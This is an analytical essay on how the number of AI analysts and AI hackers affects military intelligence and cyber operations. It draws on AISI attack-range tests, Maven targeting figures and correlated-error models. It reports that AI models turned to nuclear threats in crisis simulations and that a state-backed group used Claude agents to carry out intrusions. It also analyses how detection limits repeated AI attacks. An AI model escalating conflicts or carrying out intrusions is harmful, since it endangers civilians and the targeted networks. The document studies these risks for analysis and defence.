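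Civilians already use much of this capacity. Epoch's article on the compute crunch estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. If requests are long, civilian demand alone could exceed the Blackwell chips' total output. Some civilian use also supports the war effort, since weapons makers and power companies employ programmers. Epoch estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees each used about a million output tokens a day, as much as one AI worker at the low end of METR's range. Equipping human analysts with AI assistants could therefore take as many chips as adding the same number of AI workers.

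A government could take computing capacity from civilians by outbidding them or by law. It would have to decide how much economic damage to accept, and it would have to secure a commercial data center's building, network and staff before sending secret intelligence there. It could also look for chips beyond the largest AI developers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch.

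Electricity matters less than one might expect. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the world's stock of chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. That is about 670 watts for each H100 equivalent. At Epoch's median estimate for OpenAI, a million AI workers would then need about 46 megawatts, the output of a small power station. At the bottom of Epoch's range, they would need about 800 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips use less power for the same work. NVIDIA claims that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, although that figure is for one model under one set of speed requirements.

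A large military power could also afford to run a million AI workers. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Epoch used for GPT-5, each worker would cost $8 to $80 a day. Running a million of them every day of the year would cost about $3 billion to $29 billion.

### Compared with human intelligence and cyber forces

Dennis Blair, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2009 that about 200,000 people worked in American intelligence. The Cyber Mission Force, which carries out operations for US Cyber Command, was planned to have about 6,200 people. Epoch's median estimate of 7 million AI workers on OpenAI's hardware is 35 times the intelligence workforce and more than 1,000 times the planned cyber force. Even the low end of Epoch's range, 400,000, is twice the intelligence workforce.

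Matching the human forces would take little hardware. At METR's rates, the work of 6,200 people would take 5 to 50 billion tokens a day. A Blackwell rack averages about 10,000 tokens a second on long requests, so 6 to 55 racks would be enough. The work of 200,000 people would take about 180 to 1,800 racks, less than 4 percent of the roughly 48,000 that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

If AI could do all the work of a competent military hacker, many states, including middling powers, could afford enough hardware to match the size of the American cyber force. That hardware would fit in one large room. A force a hundred times as large would need between 550 and 5,500 racks, which far fewer states could obtain.

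Actual groups of cooperating agents are much smaller than the hardware would allow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had 10,000 agents work together for a few days on a famous mathematical problem, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. That is more agents than the Cyber Mission Force has people, but Epoch's median estimate for OpenAI a year earlier was 700 times as many workers.

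## AI analysts and planners: what extra numbers add

Twice as many chips can run about twice as many AI analysts. Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world’s militaries* calls the number of analysts a military can have "directly proportional" to its computing power, and predicts a decisive advantage for whoever makes the most of this cheap labor. The prediction holds only if twice as many analysts are worth about twice as much. That is nearly true when the extra analysts read material that nobody has read yet. But when all the analysts study one question, such as whether an enemy is about to attack, adding more soon helps almost not at all.

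### Reading everything the sensors collect

Analysts can read different files without waiting for one another, so the amount they cover grows almost in proportion to their number until they have read everything. In April 2026, a brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division took part in a large exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) reports that the brigade's intelligence section received more than 25,000 spot reports (short messages about something a drone or soldier has seen) in ten days and processed all of them with AI. If a person needed five minutes to read each report, a day's 2,500 reports would take about 208 hours, which is the work of 26 people on eight-hour shifts. Twenty-six AI workers could do the same job, and adding a thousand more would not increase the number of reports read.

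Analyzing intelligence faster can matter as much as analyzing more of it. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes a system that the US National Security Agency brought to Iraq in 2007 to counter roadside bombs. It combined intercepted communications with satellite images, soldiers' reports and information from raids. By processing the data in Iraq, the agency got information to troops in hours or even minutes instead of days or weeks. This was long before today's language models, so ordinary software and better data links can deliver part of the gain that people expect from AI analysts.

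AI analysts can only use data they have access to, so access may limit analysis more than the number of analysts does. Grossman and Goldman argue that an armed force can manage without the most advanced model if it understands its data well, and that high-quality data about warfighting is scarce. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, add that the Pentagon has no common system for getting operational data to the AI models that need it. Its contracts also often don't give it the right to train AI on data from its own operations.

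### A million analysts on one question

Suppose *N* analysts each estimate how many aircraft are at an enemy base, and the commander takes the average. Part of each analyst's error is individual, and part is common to the whole group, perhaps because they all learned from the same material or saw the same misleading image. Let *r* be the correlation between any two analysts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If σ² is the variance of one analyst's error, the variance of the average is:

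σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

For *n* independent analysts, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent analysts that the group is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As *N* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r* and goes no higher.

| Correlation of errors | 10 analysts | 1,000 analysts | 1,000,000 analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
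| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a million copies' estimates is about as accurate as averaging those of two independent analysts, and the first ten copies provide most of the improvement. If one analyst is typically wrong by 20 aircraft, the average of the million is typically wrong by about 14. A single analyst who was typically wrong by 13 would be more accurate than the million combined.

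Human analysts also share training and sources, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A government that already has hundreds of people on an important question may be close to the limit of the accuracy it can get from human analysts. AI workers could raise that limit if they made different mistakes from the people, but a few of them would be enough.

The formula assumes that nobody can tell which answer is right, so someone has to average them. Some answers are easier to check. A trial key to a coded message either produces readable text or doesn't, so only one analyst in a million has to find the right key, and more attempts help as long as they differ. Before a war starts, it is much harder to check whether a government has decided to fight.

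### How alike the mistakes of language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42 percent | 13 percent |
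| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60 percent | 33 percent |

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so human test-takers would probably show some of this agreement too. The percentages also can't be used as values of *r* in the formula, because they don't measure how often two models fail on the same question.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring *r*. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation of errors was about 0.65. At that value, even a million models would be worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The true correlation is probably lower. If a researcher rated a résumé too generously, every model would seem too harsh on it, and the researchers would count this as an error that the models shared. But even at 0.3, any number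 of models would be worth at most about 3.3 independent ones.

Those figures compare different models. If a state ran a million copies of one model, their errors would probably be more alike. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others, which found that a single model's outputs were severely alike. Changing the prompts or raising the setting that makes answers more random did not fix this. Using models from several companies helps a little. On the two leaderboards, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong, but they make fewer mistakes, so a state would still usually do better with accurate models than with diverse but poor ones.

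Giving each group of copies different evidence might help more. Kim and colleagues did not test this, because every model saw the same questions. If one group read only intercepted messages and another only satellite images, a forged message could not mislead both. But the number of separate sources limits the number of useful groups, and each group would see less of the evidence.

Similarity between models also weakens screening. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a language model to choose a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen independently. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so mistakes don't explain the whole gap. Still, an intelligence agency that used 20 models to pick out important messages could face the same problem, because when one model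 missed a message, the others would often miss it too.

### Tests of strategic judgment

The US Army War College trains senior officers in strategy and gives them an oral examination after their core courses. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026), in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, gave this examination to four commercial AI systems in February and March 2026. Three faculty panels asked each system two or three standard questions and then unscripted follow-ups. All four systems passed. On a scale where 4 is roughly an A, Claude averaged 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok 3.38, and Gemini 3.28. Six of the eight examiners rated the systems' overall performance average or better compared with graduating students.

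This is good evidence that AI can discuss strategy about as well as many senior officers, but weaker evidence that it can plan a war. The examiners knew they were grading AI, and some sessions lasted only about 15 minutes. Some answers contained factual errors; Gemini, for example, confused the Army's operating concept with the joint one. Boyce and colleagues say that the examination does not replicate the judgment and reasoning that military intellect requires.

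The panels also noticed that the models repeated themselves. ChatGPT kept returning to deterrence theory, and Gemini brought defense management into all its answers. Claude gave two panels nearly identical opening answers to the same question. A headquarters that asked a hundred copies of one model for a strategy might therefore get very similar answers.

Models from different companies can also share tendencies. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in simulated nuclear crises. Infostart's *Atomháborút is kirobbantana a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that the models turned to nuclear threats in 95 percent of the simulations and almost never made a real concession. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained but escalated suddenly under a deadline, while Claude kept its word at first but broke it when the stakes rose. Semafor's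 *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautions that the scenarios were extreme and often involved regimes facing a first strike or annihilation. Human players might have escalated too, so this is only weak evidence of a shared flaw. But a government that consulted all three models for independent opinions would often have received the same advice.

### Planning when the steps must come in order

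Planners can divide up some of their work, but other steps have to wait for earlier ones. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed for parallel computing, gives the effect. If a share *s* of the work must happen in sequence and *N* workers split the rest perfectly, then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a plan takes one person 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are steps that must be done in sequence. Ten workers would finish in 19 hours and a thousand in just over 10. Even a million would need at least 10 hours, so adding workers can't make the planning more than ten times faster. Workers who thought faster would also shorten the sequential part, but that is an improvement in quality.

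Even this limit is optimistic, because the law doesn't account for the overhead of coordination. *The Digital Battle Staff* cites a 180-experiment study by Google and MIT from December 2025, in which groups of AI agents did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on sequential tasks.

Military planning has many sequential steps. Battalions, for example, can't finish their plans until the brigade above them issues its orders. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller et al., 2024) describes current command practice as "linear and time-consuming", but treats this as a legacy of the industrial era and proposes redesigning the process around AI. A large AI staff might remove some of the waiting by working ahead. While the commander was still choosing among ten options, it could write full orders for all ten, then discard the nine not chosen. Extra numbers are useful here,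 but the workload soon becomes too large, because six decisions in a row with ten options each make a million possible plans.

The brigade at Fort Polk gained time mainly by writing its orders faster. A defending brigade usually issues orders at about the time the enemy's scouts arrive. According to the Fort Polk brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, AI helped the battalions finish theirs 72 hours ahead, which left time to rehearse and build extra obstacles. Their defense then held against three simulated chemical attacks. No similar brigade did the same exercise without AI, so we can't tell how much of this success came from the software.

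Bell's staff did not use AI to develop courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from. Bell told Breaking Defense that language models do not really understand three-dimensional space. If he is right about the models his brigade used, they were below human level at this task, and running more copies would not have helped.

An exercise at the US Army's staff college also produced a large gain in speed. DVIDS's *More than a buzzword* reports that 32 students played nine turns of an AI-run wargame in a day, compared with about two in a game that uses dice. The students spent part of each roughly 20-minute turn reading the results and sending back corrections, and more AI workers could not have shortened that part. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the AI's predictions of battle were right.

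### Maven's targets and the people who check them

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is the US military's best-known AI tool for finding targets. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, and that it generated and prioritized about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the system, says it has since reached 5,000 in a day. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were correct.

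Pentagon data put the campaign at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 342 a day. If Maven could produce 1,000 targets a day throughout, it could supply almost three times as many as American forces struck, and at 5,000 a day, nearly 15 times as many. Aircraft and munitions, or approval time, would then have limited the campaign more than the supply of targets. Extra AI analysts might still have helped choose better targets, but they would not have added many strikes.

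The main accuracy figures come from a 2024 test by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and the Corps's own analysts did so 84 percent of the time. If Maven made two readings with independent errors, at least one would be right 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.4²), the same rate as one analyst. But someone would still have to tell which reading was right, and identical copies would mostly repeat each other's mistakes. The test is two years old, and Kane and Chaudhry say nobody outside the program knows whether the gap has closed since.

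People must also check the targets. US doctrine calls for positively identifying each one, estimating the harm to civilians and reviewing the strike's legality before a commander approves it. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If each took ten minutes of human review, 167 reviewers would have to be working at any moment, or about 500 people in three shifts. With fewer reviewers, decisions would be delayed or reviews would get shorter.

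Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation that reported that Israel's Lavender system marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at 10 percent, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, yet reviewers spent only around 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. Kane and Chaudhry also note that in 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq and killed three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust them.

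Too little trust is also a problem, because staff who distrust a tool will ignore it or repeat its work. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* notes that research on attitudes to technology finds both too much trust and too little. Pfaff's *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) argues that armed forces should therefore consider how well people and machines think together, as well as how reliable a model is.

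AI reviewers would be faster than people, but they may make the same mistakes as the AI analysts they check. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, and it gave especially inflated scores to some models from the same company. AI reviewers could check whether analysts had followed procedure, but they would be a poor safeguard against errors they share with the analysts.

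### RAND on who holds the information

Even a very capable AI would not let one headquarters direct everything, according to ScienceBlog's summary of RAND's 2026 report on AI and warfare. RAND expects mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them, to survive because command depends more on who holds which information than on how much thinking anyone can do. A front-line unit and its headquarters each know things the other does not, and AI would make both more capable without giving either the other's knowledge. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* draws on a theoretical model by Bradford Witt and Sorin Adam Matei that also puts managing these differences in knowledge at the center of mission command.

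The report adds a mathematical argument about combining data from many sensors. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For example, if three sensors each detect the same ten vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to group the detections by vehicle. With eleven vehicles there are 121 times as many, and with twelve more than 17,000 times as many. A thousand times as much computing power would therefore let an exhaustive search handle only one more vehicle.

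That argument is weaker than it sounds, since analysts rarely need a perfect solution and approximate methods often work well. Missing information is a more serious obstacle. No number of analysts can find a tank that no sensor has detected. The AI-run deception that RAND expects could include timing movements for gaps in satellite coverage and sending false radio traffic.

But some of the differences RAND describes exist because nobody has time to pass the information on. A platoon may have hours of drone video that it never sends because no one is free to watch it. An AI worker could watch the video and send a two-line summary. With enough AI workers, headquarters could therefore learn much of what only the front line knows now, though not what nobody has recorded. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, expects commanders and staffs to spend less time assembling information and more time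 interpreting it.

### Where cheap analysis would still change outcomes

Extra AI analysts should help most where a state has useful material that no one has examined. A state might record thousands of hours of phone calls in a language that few of its analysts speak, or buy more commercial satellite images than its staff can look at. The first AI workers assigned to such a backlog would contribute nearly as much as the same number of trained people. If the backlog contains the position of an enemy fleet, finding that position a few hours sooner could decide which side fires first. Submarines and mobile missile launchers are harder to find this way, because sensors may never have detected them.

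Small units could gain too. An army gives a large planning staff to a division but not to a platoon. With AI workers, each of a thousand platoons could have a small staff working on its own problem. Since these problems are separate, the total benefit would grow almost in proportion to the number of workers. This would suit mission command, because the planning would happen where the local information is.

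Poorer states might benefit most, since they start with fewer analysts. But many would have to rely on foreign AI, which Freethink compares to replacing an army's management team with foreign software. This reliance would also make correlated errors easier for an enemy to exploit. If all thousand platoons planned with the same commercial model, an enemy could buy access to it, look for a mistake it makes repeatedly, and exploit that mistake along the whole front.

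## AI hackers: what extra numbers add

Hackers soon find out whether they have succeeded, unlike analysts judging an enemy's intentions. If failures have only minor consequences, a state could let 999 AI hackers fail as long as one succeeds. Hacking therefore looks like the kind of mental work in which using more AIs could do most to make up for their ordinary skill.

### Repeated attempts at a long attack

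Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If *N* attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here (1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^*N* is the chance that all *N* attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent in a hundred attempts, and at least one success is almost certain in a thousand.

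Breaking into a large network takes many steps, and each extra step lowers *p*. If an attack has *k* steps and each succeeds with probability *q*, a run through the whole attack succeeds with probability *q* to the power *k*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated attack with 32 steps. For an attack of that length, the formula gives:

| Success rate per step | Success rate of a whole run | Runs needed to expect one success | Runs needed for a 95 percent chance |
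|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 19 percent | 5 | 14 |
| 90 percent | 3.4 percent | 29 | 86 |
| 80 percent | 0.08 percent | about 1,260 | about 3,800 |
| 70 percent | 0.001 percent | about 90,000 | about 270,000 |
| 50 percent | 1 in 4.3 billion | 4.3 billion | 13 billion |

If an AI hacker has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each step, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of 100 runs will succeed. At 70 percent per step, the chance is about 0.1 percent. Raising the success rate from 70 to 90 percent therefore helps as much as running about 3,100 times as many hackers. More hackers can make up for a small gap in skill, but as the gap grows, the number needed soon becomes impossible to reach.

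This calculation assumes that one failed step ends the run. If the hacker can try again, a step with a 70 percent success rate takes about 1.4 tries on average, and the whole attack takes about 46 tries instead of 90,000 runs. Hackers can also continue from where others stopped. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model built on progress a different model had already made, which saved time and money. Whether a failure ends the run depends largely on the defender. A watchful defender may shut an intruder out after one mistake, but if nobody is watching the network, the intruder can keep trying.

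### Blind spots, detection and patching

Copies of the same model are not independent, so if the model can't do a necessary step, every copy will fail there. Suppose a model can never break into 40 percent of networks and has a 3.4 percent chance per run of breaking into each of the others. After 100 runs, its chance of breaking into a randomly chosen network is 58 percent, and more runs can't raise that above 60 percent. Averaging more analysts' estimates has a similar limit when their errors are correlated.

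In tests on *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks for testing AI attackers, the models' results varied greatly between runs, so repeating an attack should sometimes help. But the models overlooked hidden points of entry, and copies with the same blind spot would keep overlooking them. A mixture of models should do somewhat better, because different models had different strengths when AISI used several leading ones to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems.

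Detection is a bigger problem for a state that relies on numbers, because each failure may help the defender. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that every attempt risks being noticed and prompting the defender to act. Suppose each run has a chance *p* of succeeding and a chance *d* of exposing the flaw it relies on, after which the defender fixes the flaw and all later runs fail. If the runs take place one after another, the chance of ever succeeding is:

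p / (p + d)

This holds even with unlimited runs. With a 3.4 percent success rate and a 10 percent chance of exposure, the attacker eventually succeeds only 26 percent of the time. A better hacker with a 60 percent success rate and the same chance of exposure would succeed 86 percent of the time. Running many attacks at once might let one succeed before the repair is made, but a sudden increase in intruders is also easier to notice.

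Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *AgentCyberRange* also found that AI attackers left warning signs when they faced defenses. If newer models are quieter, *d* will fall and repetition will become more useful, but that gain would come from better AI.

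### AISI's 32-step network

AISI calls its simulated company network The Last Ones. The attack runs from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the main tests, each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* puts its average at around 22 steps.

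With only ten runs each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be due to chance. But the later version of Mythos Preview also finished three of ten runs on a second network, modeled on an industrial control system, which the earlier version had never completed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* adds that many early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer, harder tests revealed a large gap in their ability to turn flaws into working attacks.

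If the runs are independent, extra runs of the earlier version of Mythos Preview can easily make up for its lower success rate. Three runs of it have a 66 percent chance of at least one success, slightly more than the 60 percent chance for a single run of the later version.

Opus 4.6 is harder to judge because we can't tell from its average of 16 steps whether it was equally likely to fail at every step or could not do a particular one. If it was equally likely to fail at every step, the average implies a success rate of about 95 percent per step, so it should finish about one run in five. Ten failures in a row would then be unlucky but possible, with a chance of about 9 percent, and four runs would be worth one run of the later Mythos Preview. But if it stopped because it could not do a particular step, a million runs would fail in the same place.

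*RangeFactory* (2026) tested attackers on 1,148 simulated networks and found a substantial gap between breaking into a first machine and sustaining an attack across several. Fewer runs remain after each step even if every step has the same success rate, so the gap doesn't prove that the later steps are harder.

AISI's networks are also easier targets than most military networks should be. The models start with access to the network, nobody tries to stop them, and they face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but does not claim that it could defeat strong defenses. *Sovereign by necessity?* discusses a July 2026 British and American assessment that used a 32-step network, and concludes that complete attacks on weakly defended networks are no longer confined to a few closed models. A state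 may therefore be able to run capable AI hackers on its own hardware, where no foreign company can cut them off.

### More tokens or a better model

The tests also give a rough estimate of how far extra effort can substitute for a better model. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular tested models with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the one before.

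AISI illustrates the effect with a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, so 25 times the tokens gives six times the success rate. The 50 million tokens would also be enough for 25 separate short runs. If the model has a 5 percent chance on every task in each run, those runs would solve about 72 percent of tasks. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, they would still solve only 5 percent. An average success rate across different tasks therefore shouldn't be used directly in the repeated-attempt formula.

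Some attacks need one long run. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten hackers with 3 million tokens each therefore could not replace one with 30 million unless they built on one another's work. Across cyber and programming tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens needed rises roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. A task that takes a person an hour uses millions of tokens, and a week-long task uses billions.

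AISI also measures the longest task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, this length rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length with 2.5 million tokens was doubling every 4.7 months as models improved. At that rate, models would need about 13 months of improvement to match the sevenfold gain from using 20 times as many tokens.

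That comparison is approximate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved faster than the earlier trend, and the estimates for long tasks rely on few examples. Older models also gain less from extra tokens because they tend to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. A state therefore can't assume that 20 times the effort would make a two-year-old model as capable as a current one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's apparent limit may come from the test's caps on time or turns, so some older models may be more capable than their results suggest.

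These budgets affect how many AI hackers a state could run. Twenty hours is two and a half working days, so a run of 100 million tokens uses 40 million for each day of human work. That is 5 to 50 times as many as METR's programming tasks took, so the same chips would run correspondingly fewer hackers. The difference in compute may be smaller, because AISI counts total tokens, and many of them are probably stored text that takes little compute to reread.

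Money would still be a minor obstacle for a large state. AISI's runs, capped at 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If a run twice as long cost $120, the 90,000 runs needed at a 70 percent success rate per step would cost about $11 million, but the expected cost at 50 percent per step would be around $500 billion. Newer models may cost more per token, but for moderately skilled AI hackers, shared blind spots and detection are likely to be more serious limits than price.

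### AI-run intrusions in the field

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected in September and attributed to a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organizations around the world. Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by themselves. An Anthropic official told The Wall Street Journal that the attackers succeeded in as many as four cases, or up to about 13 percent.

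If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work they would otherwise have done, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. This is an upper estimate, because people may have kept the most time-consuming decisions. The campaign is still a real example of AI labor increasing the number of targets a group can attack.

Attacking many targets helps most when breaking into any one of them is enough. At a success rate of 13 percent, a group that attacks 30 organizations will almost certainly break into at least one, but each organization still has an 87 percent chance of escaping. Those odds may suit a spy agency that is satisfied with whatever it can get, but not a commander who has to disable one specific air defense network on a particular morning.

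In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that the company detected the intruders almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents.

Experts disagree about whether states lack hackers. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects, chiefly because states could not assemble enough experts. He expects AI to relieve that shortage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also describes a scarce workforce, citing a finding that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average and that specialists in finding flaws stayed relevant for only about three years. But a panelist quoted by Golden Gate Institute says that state attackers generally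 have the technical ability but lack the intelligence they need about their targets.

Both views could be right about different operations. A major power probably has enough experts for a few important targets, where better intelligence would help more than extra hackers. Attacking hundreds of networks at once would probably take more experts than it has, and AI workers would make such a campaign possible.

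Sulmeyer also says that attackers struggle to predict what their operations will achieve. A large campaign could partly solve this problem. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance against each of 100 targets and the results are independent, the number of successes will usually be between 21 and 39, though nobody can predict which targets they will be. That many successes might be enough to disrupt an enemy's railways, but would be useless for a plan that requires every attack to work. If all the attacks relied on one flaw, a single repair could stop most of them.

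### Better code and old systems

RAND argues in its 2026 report on AI and warfare that AI could help defenders by writing better code. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the report, attackers currently have the advantage because they need only one flaw among millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. If AI tools removed most flaws before software went into use, attackers would have far fewer to find.

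The repeated-attempt formula gives the size of this effect. If a program has *V* flaws and each of *N* hackers has an independent chance *f* of finding any given flaw, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − (1 − f) to the power *NV*. For a given *f*, the result depends only on the product *NV*. If AI cuts the number of flaws to a tenth, an attacker needs ten times as many hackers for the same chance of success. If no flaws remain that the attacker's hackers can find, adding more of them doesn't help.

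RAND also sees a danger for defenders, who must protect their AI systems too. An attacker who takes over an AI security monitor could gain control of the whole network. If one popular model writes the same mistake into thousands of programs, a hacker who finds it once could exploit it widely.

The main objection is that better new code doesn't repair old systems. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* describes old networks, industrial control systems, small businesses and open-source software as fragile and in need of help. Armed forces depend on many of these. They also keep ships and aircraft for decades, and may be unable to take equipment out of use whenever someone finds a flaw. AI could write the repair in minutes, but people would still have to test and install it. RAND's researchers say AI agents may quickly exploit partly repaired systems.

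### When both sides have mass

A state that gains a million AI hackers may face an opponent with a million AI defenders. The Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* notes that attack and defense need similar skills, so a government could move its AI workers from one to the other. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that equal growth on both sides could first help attackers and then help defenders.

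Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each worker on either side has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any given flaw. The attacker breaks in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has not found and fixed. If each side finds a given flaw with probability *x*, the attacker can use it with probability *x*(1 − *x*). That probability is highest when *x* is one half, and it falls towards zero as both sides find nearly every flaw.

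| Workers on each side | Attacker's chance if the defender fixes every flaw it finds | Attacker's chance if one found flaw in ten stays unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 percent | 18 percent |
| 100 | 83 percent | 84 percent |
| 1,000 | 99.5 percent | 99.8 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.1 percent | 88 percent |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, increasing both workforces from 10 to 1,000 makes the attacker almost certain to succeed, but a further increase to 10,000 makes the defender almost completely safe. If the defender leaves one in ten of those flaws unfixed, most of its gain disappears. Better code, with 2 flaws instead of 20, would then reduce the attacker's chance of success at 10,000 workers from 88 to 19 percent.

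The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out stolen passwords, detection after a break-in and differences in how hard flaws are to find. Even so, the most important question when both sides have mass is how completely the defender can repair the flaws its workers find. According to an article in War on the Rocks, which side benefits from AI tools that find flaws depends on how fast people can exploit the flaws compared with how fast they can patch them.

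Most near-term forecasts favor attackers. The National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* predicts that AI will reduce the time, expertise and effort that attacks require, but says that investment and collaboration may later shift the advantage to defenders. Irregular Warfare Initiative also expects short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders. According to CSET, defenders could gain more because they can delay intruders and AI can take over tasks that currently overwhelm security staff, though mistakes could still give attackers the advantage.

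Maschmeyer (2026) is more confident about defense because he thinks AI is very good at detection but struggles with deception, which intruders need to stay hidden. That may be true of the models he discusses, but his argument is about how capable AI is rather than how much of it is deployed. An AI hacker that matched a competent human would be just as good at deception. If both sides used human-level AI, the defender's advantage would have to come from something else, such as having enough staff to examine every alarm.

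*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examined nine arguments for an attacker's advantage, nine for a defender's and 48 others about the character of cyber conflict. It concluded that the field is too varied for one answer, so a military comparison has to consider particular networks. A well-funded headquarters with modern software could become safer as both sides add AI workers, while a port that relies on old control systems becomes more exposed. Networks that control nuclear weapons need to be assessed separately because even a small chance of failure may be unacceptable.

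Tests of AI attackers against AI defenders are at an early stage. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time in simulated networks that did not respond to the attack. It proposes networks in which an AI defender adapts to the attack, so better models help both sides. To measure how much extra workers help, researchers would also have to vary the number on each side while keeping the model the same.

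### Lanchester's equations in cyber conflict

Lanchester's equations describe forces that destroy each other's units, so they fit hacking poorly. When a defender detects an AI hacker, the attacker loses access to the network or the use of a flaw, but can start the same copy again elsewhere. Losing the use of a flaw affects every other hacker that relied on it, however many there are.

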